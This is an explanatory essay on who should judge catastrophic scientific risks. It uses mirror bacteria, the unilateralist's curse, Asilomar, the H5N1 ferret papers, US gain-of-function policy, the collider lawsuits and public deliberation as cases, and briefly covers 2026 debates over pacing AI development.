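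Scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that they could not rule out mirror bacteria causing "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans (quoted in Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about*, 2024). They thought even a mirror bacterium that could live in only a few places might do unprecedented and irreversible harm.

### Why an accident would be enough

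Mirror bacteria could cause harm even if nobody intended it. One proposed use for them is to carry treatments around the body without provoking the immune system, and the same ability to avoid an immune response would make them dangerous if they escaped.

According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report published with the *Science* article warned that well-meaning research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who helped raise the alarm, imagines a future drug company promising to keep its mirror organisms safely contained. Ordinary germs have escaped from laboratories that made similar promises.

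There are several possible ways to limit the damage, but all of them have weaknesses:

- **Safety switches.** Designers could make the organism depend on something that only the laboratory supplies. But Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), the notes of a British expert meeting, warns that evolution or a malicious person might remove such a safeguard.
- **Antibiotics.** Some existing drugs should work on mirror bacteria, but most rely on the handedness of their targets. Nobody could treat every wild animal and plant.
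- **Vaccines.** WHO thinks researchers could probably develop them for people, but would struggle to make and distribute them in time.
- **Natural enemies.** The scientists behind the warning considered making mirror viruses to attack the bacteria, but did not expect them to be a sufficient defence.

If this is right, mirror bacteria would be close to what Nielsen calls a dominant recipe for ruin, one with no workable defence.

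### How the alarm spread

Chemists made the first mirror-image protein in 1992. Other chemists, at Purdue University, soon pointed out that ordinary life would have no defence against an escaped mirror organism. Few people took much notice, because nobody was close to making one.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects to the US government's National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were one of their favourites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," Glass told Ornes. That year the foundation granted three million dollars for work towards synthetic mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Funders in China and Germany paid for related research.

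Glass recalls that the meeting in Virginia had no immunologist or infectious disease specialist. Neither the chemists nor the biologists knew how far the other group had got. Seeing the danger required knowledge from more than one of these fields, so more of the same research would not necessarily have revealed it.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began looking into the risk with money from Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his worries to the microbiologist David Relman over dinner, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope, but none could reassure him. A larger group then spent months trying to show that the danger wasn't real. It included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant and says she is embarrassed that she wasn't the one to raise the risks.

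In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published their warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. In February 2025, participants at a meeting marking fifty years since the Asilomar conference on gene splicing issued a statement against creating mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a major funder of science, has said it will not support work leading to a mirror microbe.

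In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board also warned about mirror life. Its brief, *Mirror Life*, calls the risks from mirror molecules low and those from self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", and recommends a global forum to agree on red lines. The American ban on federal funding followed in July, and scientists and policymakers met in Singapore in September to discuss what rules there should be.

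### The doubters

Several scientists think the danger is remote or overstated. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, puts them at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. In an earlier Scientific American article, *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he said that a mirror bacterium would compete too poorly to survive well.

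There are also biological reasons for doubt. A mirror bacterium's chemistry might keep it from harming the body as well as from alerting it. Many dangerous bacteria enter our cells using molecules that fit ours, and a mirror version's might not fit. The immune system can also recognise both the left-handed and right-handed forms of some sugars found on the surface of ordinary germs. The British experts concluded that nobody knows how far a mirror bacterium's weaker ability to infect would offset the body's weaker defences against it.

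Esvelt answers that even if the first mirror bacterium were too fragile to survive outside the lab, people could genetically engineer hardier versions. He thinks no one has seriously undermined the main argument. But he has spent years working on the danger and is one of the best-known people warning about it, so independent tests of the argument would be better evidence than his confidence.

Researchers can learn something about the danger of mirror bacteria by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which can't multiply. These experiments could show whether the body detects such molecules, but not how a living mirror organism would behave in a forest, and researchers can't release one to find out.

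Doubt about the danger is not enough to justify making a mirror bacterium. Suppose the chance that it could spread and kill everyone is only one in a thousand, and the chance that it would escape is one in a hundred. The overall chance of extinction is then one in 100,000, and the expected number of deaths is 80,000. Mirror bacteria would have to offer remarkable benefits to justify that risk. Ellington himself doesn't dismiss the subject and wants more study because so much is unknown.

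Experts also disagree about how soon mirror life could be created. The scientists who wrote in *Science* expected it to be at least a decade away, and the British experts thought it was at least decades away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which the research institute RAND published in November, says that it might be possible in ten to 30 years. Sebastian Oehm, who helped to write the warning, told BBC Science Focus that it would take "both the ingredients and the recipe". Nobody has either. But in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, made of ordinary molecules, that could grow and divide for a few generations. The cell is not a living organism, though it is a step towards one. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that a powerful enough AI system could make mirror bacteria possible considerably sooner.

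### Why so few people object

James Smith, who leads a nonprofit set up to study the risks of mirror life, told Ornes that nobody now really believes people should make it. People rarely agree this much about a limit on science, and they do here for several reasons.

Mirror bacteria would offer few benefits that people couldn't get in other ways. Their main practical use would be to make mirror medicines, and WHO thinks chemists could make enough of these molecules without the bacteria. The British experts were less optimistic, noting that chemists can't yet produce some promising molecules in large amounts. So a ban may mean giving up some useful medicines, but better chemistry could reduce that loss.

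No company sells mirror bacteria, and no patients depend on them. The companies in this field, including one that Oehm co-founded, work on mirror molecules, which a narrow ban would not affect. In the influenza dispute, by contrast, Fouchier was defending research his laboratory already did. The scientists with the most to lose from a ban on mirror bacteria, such as Adamala and Glass, support it.

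Researchers also don't need to make mirror life to prepare for a natural threat. Virologists say they enhance influenza viruses to prepare for natural pandemics, which will come whether or not the research goes ahead. But mirror life can't arise by itself, because evolution works in small steps and can't reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. People would need a defence against it only if someone made it. Deutsch's warning about standing still is therefore a weak objection to such a narrow ban.

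These conditions are rare. Nuclear power, virology and artificial intelligence all have large benefits, established institutions and many people whose careers depend on them. The agreement about mirror bacteria shows that scientists can give up a project before anyone gets hurt, but not that they would if it were already making money or curing people.

### Where to draw the line

Anyone writing the rule faces von Neumann's problem again, because research toward mirror medicines is also progress toward mirror life.

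| Where forbidden work begins | What stays legal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A living mirror organism | All work on mirror molecules and cell parts | There may be little warning if the last step is easy |
| Mirror ribosomes | Mirror molecules made in other ways | Patients may wait longer for some medicines |
| Long strands of mirror DNA | Short strands, for medicines and medical tests | It would hinder work on storing data in mirror DNA |
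| All mirror biology | Ordinary biology | It would stop useful research and tests of the danger itself |

Adamala would stop short of making mirror versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, because she thinks the rest of the path to a mirror organism would then be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks a large gap would remain, and that mirror ribosomes might produce medicines more efficiently than chemists can. A ban would sacrifice useful drugs for little extra safety if Zhu is right, but if Adamala is right, allowing mirror ribosomes would leave only a short step between legal work and a catastrophe.

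They disagree mainly about how hard the last step is. Research on ordinary synthetic cells should partly answer that question without anyone making mirror ribosomes, although it would also bring the missing recipe closer. Until then, waiting seems better, because a government that wrongly delays mirror ribosomes can still get most of the medicines later.

Two recent proposals would make the rules more targeted. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, argues for clear and narrow red lines instead of a framework that tries to anticipate every danger, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The commentary in the Straits Times proposes watching researchers more closely as they combine abilities that bring them closer to making a mirror organism. A government could combine these approaches by banning the organism outright and requiring special permission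 for the riskier work leading to it.

Enforcing a ban would be harder than agreeing on one. No binding worldwide ban exists, and rules about government funding often don't apply to privately funded laboratories. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could check orders for signs of forbidden work. Officials would also need to recognise an escape, but the British experts warned in 2025 that existing monitoring methods would miss mirror organisms. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have a way to detect them. Detection would help people respond to a leak, but it would not reveal a secret laboratory before a leak happened.

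The ban needs little enforcement now, because the work is extremely difficult and a germ that would kill its makers is a poor weapon. A government has much less reason to cheat than the Soviet Union had. But the United Nations advisers expect further progress on mirror molecules to make mirror life cheaper and easier to create, so more people will be able to try. Some of them may sincerely believe the danger is exaggerated.

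## Who should judge the risk?

Kate Adamala and Ting Zhu disagree about how close mirror ribosomes would bring anyone to making a mirror organism. Both know more about this than almost any official who might have to settle it. But both have careers in the field, and a mistake could kill people who have never heard of either of them. An ideal judge would understand the experiment, have nothing to gain from a particular answer, and have some right to decide for everyone exposed to the danger, but no real candidate fully meets all three conditions.

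| Judge | What they know | What might bias them | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher | Most about the experiment | Career and grants | Employer and funder |
| The profession | The field, including rivals' mistakes | Money and freedom for the field | Its own members |
| The state | Expert advice and secret intelligence | Votes and military advantage | Its own citizens |
| Courts | What each side tells them | Usually little | The law |
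| International bodies | Advice from many countries | Pressure from governments | Member governments |
| The public | Little at first, more after hearing experts | Vivid fears and hopes | Nobody |

### When one yes is enough

Many experiments need only the agreement of the people who want to do them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when any one of several parties can act alone, the act happens too often, even if everybody means well, because whoever most underestimates the harm goes ahead. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

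Suppose that 20 laboratories could each carry out a harmful project, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36 per cent, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one proceeds. That risk would be 23 per cent with five laboratories and 92 per cent with 50, even though each laboratory is as careful as before.

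Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* includes the introduction of rabbits to Australia among its examples. In 1859, a landowner in Victoria released about two dozen of them for hunting. It made no difference that his neighbours had not done so, because one release was enough.

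Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. There are several ways to follow it:

- **Deliberate first.** The laboratories share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts.
- **Learn from other people's restraint.** Suppose that half of such projects are good and each laboratory judges correctly 95 per cent of the time. A laboratory that thinks a project is safe can be 95 per cent confident. But if it learns that the other 19 all judged the project harmful, the odds are about 10<sup>23</sup> to one that they are right.
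- **Defer.** Each laboratory accepts a vote or the decision of some institution, even when it disagrees.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people wrongly assume the unilateralist's curse affects every kind of agent. Someone who allows for it in advance will act less often. But other people's restraint is evidence of danger only if they considered the project and rejected it, not if they never thought of it or couldn't afford it.

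Giving every laboratory a veto produces the mirror image of the problem. If each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good project harmful, there is a 64 per cent chance that somebody blocks it. Rules between these extremes do much better:

| Laboratories that must approve, out of 20 | Chance that a harmful project proceeds | Chance that a good project fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Practically zero |
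| 2 | 26% | Practically zero |
| 4 | 1.6% | Practically zero |
| 11 | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 90 million |
| 17 | Practically zero | 1.6% |
| 19 | Practically zero | 26% |
| 20 | Practically zero | 64% |

Even very unequal stakes don't justify a veto in this example. If good and harmful projects are equally common, and wrongly proceeding is a million times worse than wrongly refusing, the best rule is to proceed when at least 13 laboratories approve.

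These figures assume that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed paper, they will all make the same mistake, and a harmful project will have a 5 per cent chance of going ahead under any rule. A lone objector also deserves more weight if she knows something the others don't. One immunologist at the 2019 meeting in Virginia might have contributed more than another 20 synthetic biologists.

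A reply on the same forum, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Mavericks have often been right. In 1984, the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of bacteria to show that they caused stomach disease, which most specialists doubted. He later shared a Nobel Prize, but his experiment endangered mainly himself.

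### Asilomar

The best-known attempt by scientists to judge the risks of their own work began in 1974, when Paul Berg, David Baltimore and other leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone some gene-splicing experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger, so riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them. They also agreed to put off a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous germs.

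The scientists at Asilomar understood the subject, and they had raised the alarm about work they wanted to do. But the organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety. Baltimore told the participants at the start that they would not discuss biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. The narrow agenda helped them agree within four days, but the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was already building its secret biological weapons programme.

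Hardly anyone at Asilomar represented the people who would live near the laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had made public policy in private. On the last evening, a few lawyers warned the scientists that an accident could lead to lawsuits.

The good safety record of gene splicing since then could mean that the biologists judged well, or only that the work was never very dangerous.

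In 1976, the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing those guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and strengthens the safety committees at research institutions. This time officials held six regional listening sessions before writing the draft, and anyone may comment on it until October 19.

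### The bird flu papers

By 2011, the American government had a standing board of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to advise it on dangerous research. That autumn the board examined two papers on H5N1 bird flu, one from Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Both laboratories had made versions of the virus that spread between ferrets through the air. In December, the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

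The World Health Organization held its own meeting in Geneva in February 2012. The 22 participants, who included Fouchier and Kawaoka, favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. An international body had a good claim to be involved. Fouchier had started from an Indonesian strain, and most of the people catching bird flu were in Asia. An American board would have decided which scientists in those countries could see the details. But the meeting was not an independent review, because Fouchier and Kawaoka were helping to judge their own papers.

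In March, the American board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. The revisions made it clearer that ferrets infected with Fouchier's virus through the air had not died from it, and the board heard more about how the results could help people watch for dangerous strains in nature. Board member Michael Osterholm complained in a letter that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome.

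A good judge should be willing to change their mind after hearing new evidence. The board saw the papers only after both laboratories had finished their experiments, which was a bigger problem.

### American policy since 2012

The government then tried to review such work earlier, and it has changed the rules repeatedly:

- In March 2012, it told agencies to review seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous germs and toxins.
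- In February 2013, it issued further rules for bird flu research, which Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, links to the dispute over the ferret experiments.
- In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped funding work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new review process, which examined only a few projects.
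- In May 2024, it announced rules that would send more studies to special review, though they were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).
- On May 5, 2025, the day before those rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. They took more than 14 months.

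Marc Lipsitch told the New York Times that the 2024 rules deserved an A minus, but objected that the public would not get detailed information about the risky research under review (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). People can hardly hold reviewers to account without knowing what they decided or why.

The July 2026 policy divides the judgment among several parties:

1. The lead researcher declares in writing whether the project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research.
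2. If it might be, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the researcher to weigh the risks and benefits. The US Government encourages institutions to add local residents to these committees but does not require it.
3. The funding agency checks the declaration and sends borderline projects to a single independent board.
4. The board makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days, and the agency decides.

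The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes much of the policy and notes that it makes the lead researcher responsible. That makes sense insofar as the lead researcher knows the work well. But the policy gives researchers reasons both to hide risks and to exaggerate them. A researcher who reports a possible danger faces a long review and may lose the grant, while one who fails to report a danger can lose federal funding for up to five years.

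If the researcher, the committee and the board each had an independent 5 per cent chance of missing a danger, only one dangerous project in 8,000 would get past all three. But the board relies partly on a risk assessment that the researcher and the committee wrote, so it may repeat their mistakes. The board may also never see a project that the researcher declares harmless, unless the agency spots the problem or the board finds it in a random audit of up to a quarter of such declarations.

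The board will include scientists, doctors, ethicists and security officials, but the policy does not list ordinary citizens as members. The board must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a report every year.

The new system was not yet running in early October 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the agencies 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to publish guidance, so the deadlines are October 18 and November 17. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, 40 projects remain suspended until then, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

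The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. The society's members know the work well but also depend on funding for it, so their objections deserve an answer but shouldn't settle the matter. Even Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for years, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could turn out "too permissive" or "too restrictive". The outcome depends largely on how the board interprets the policy.

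### Courts and the collider

Judges usually have no stake in an experiment, and they are used to hearing both sides. In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider until it had a fuller safety review. The court dismissed the case that September without deciding whether the collider was safe. The judge ruled that American environmental law did not apply because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of the collider and did not control it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 and called the alleged harm speculative.

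European courts also declined to intervene. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in August 2008. Germany's constitutional court rejected another complaint in 2010, saying that the complainant had to explain coherently how the disaster could happen and could not rely on a general distrust of science.

A court that wanted to examine the physics would have had trouble finding an independent expert witness. Judges normally test one expert's evidence by hearing another's, but most people who could assess the collider worked on it, wanted its results, or had colleagues who did. Four of the five people who wrote its main safety report in 2008 worked at CERN, the laboratory that was building it. Most of the critics had no such interest, but they also had little training in particle physics.

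Experts with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and CERN's physicists published their arguments for others to check, but a judge couldn't evaluate them. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson suggested that judges could examine things they do understand, such as whether the theory behind the safety case had changed recently or whether the reviewers' careers depended on the answer.

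Courts are also better at dealing with harm that has already happened, such as an injury from a faulty car, than with predicted harm. Someone who sues because they fear the end of the world has no injury to show the judge or seek money for, and must rely on a prediction.

### Experts or everyone?

In 2026, companies, employees and governments all claimed a say in how fast artificial intelligence should advance. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators and coordinate their pace. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, while ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV, and gave up shares he would have received by staying.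 Giving up the shares suggests that he was sincere, but it isn't evidence that AI is as dangerous as he said. Recently departed employees also testified at a New York City Council hearing on October 5, KSAT reported. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, but on September 29 he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The companies know the most about their systems but also profit from them. Trump can claim an electoral mandate only from the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people.

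Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small and unusual group has too much influence over how the world thinks about existential risk. They say that its leading writers mostly combine three beliefs:

- Technology should eventually transform human beings into something better.
- The best future is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, however many people it takes to produce it.
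- What happens in the very distant future matters more than what happens now.

Few people hold all of these. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes the second belief. Bostrom considers permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe, even if life stayed fair and sustainable for a billion years, and Cremer and Kemp also doubt that most people would agree. The research centres are mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their money comes from very rich donors.

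Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular moral view can be true, but they object that such views affect practical advice, often without anyone noticing. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next century, but in *The Precipice* he recommends research into making advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping it. Someone who cared less about reaching a high-technology future might prefer a moratorium. Similarly, some people would find Bostrom's remedy of global surveillance reasonable, and others would find it appalling. Cremer and Kemp want diverse groups of citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking, and they want researchers to study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be.

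One objection to letting the public decide is that most people know very little about virology or particle physics. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed why this matters. Suppose 10,001 people vote on whether an experiment is dangerous, and each has an independent 51 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each person's chance is 49 per cent. A large vote therefore amplifies even a slight tendency towards truth or error. On technical questions where the obvious answer is wrong, a few specialists may do far better than a referendum.

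Voters also have interests, and may accept a danger that falls mainly on foreigners or on people not yet born, none of whom can vote. And the public can't debate a danger that nobody has noticed. A citizens' meeting in 2019, before a few specialists worked out the threat from mirror bacteria, would probably have liked the idea of making them as much as the biologists did.

These replies are strongest on how likely a disaster is and much weaker on how much risk is acceptable. A physicist may be the best person to say that a collider has a one in ten million chance of killing everybody, which comes to 800 expected deaths. But her training gives her no special authority to say that the discovery is worth that risk to the people who might die.

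In practice, the two questions are hard to separate. Suppose citizens decided that no laboratory may run more than a one in a million chance of starting a pandemic. The risk from Fouchier's research would be well below that limit by his own estimate and well above it by Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The citizens would then have to decide which experts to believe, which the judges in the collider cases also found difficult.

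Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked residents to judge the risk in 1976, when Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for gene splicing. The city council asked for a halt to the riskier experiments and appointed a board that included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a heating-oil dealer, but no molecular biologists. The board spent more than 100 hours on the subject and had scientists from the two sides question each other in front of it. In January 1977, it recommended letting the research go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the national guidelines required. The residents had months to notice which scientists could answer the other side's questions, so they did not have to work out the biology alone. But the board could speak only for the roughly 100,000 people who lived in Cambridge, and a germ that escaped from Harvard could have infected people anywhere. A laboratory that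 disliked the city's rules could also have moved to the next town.
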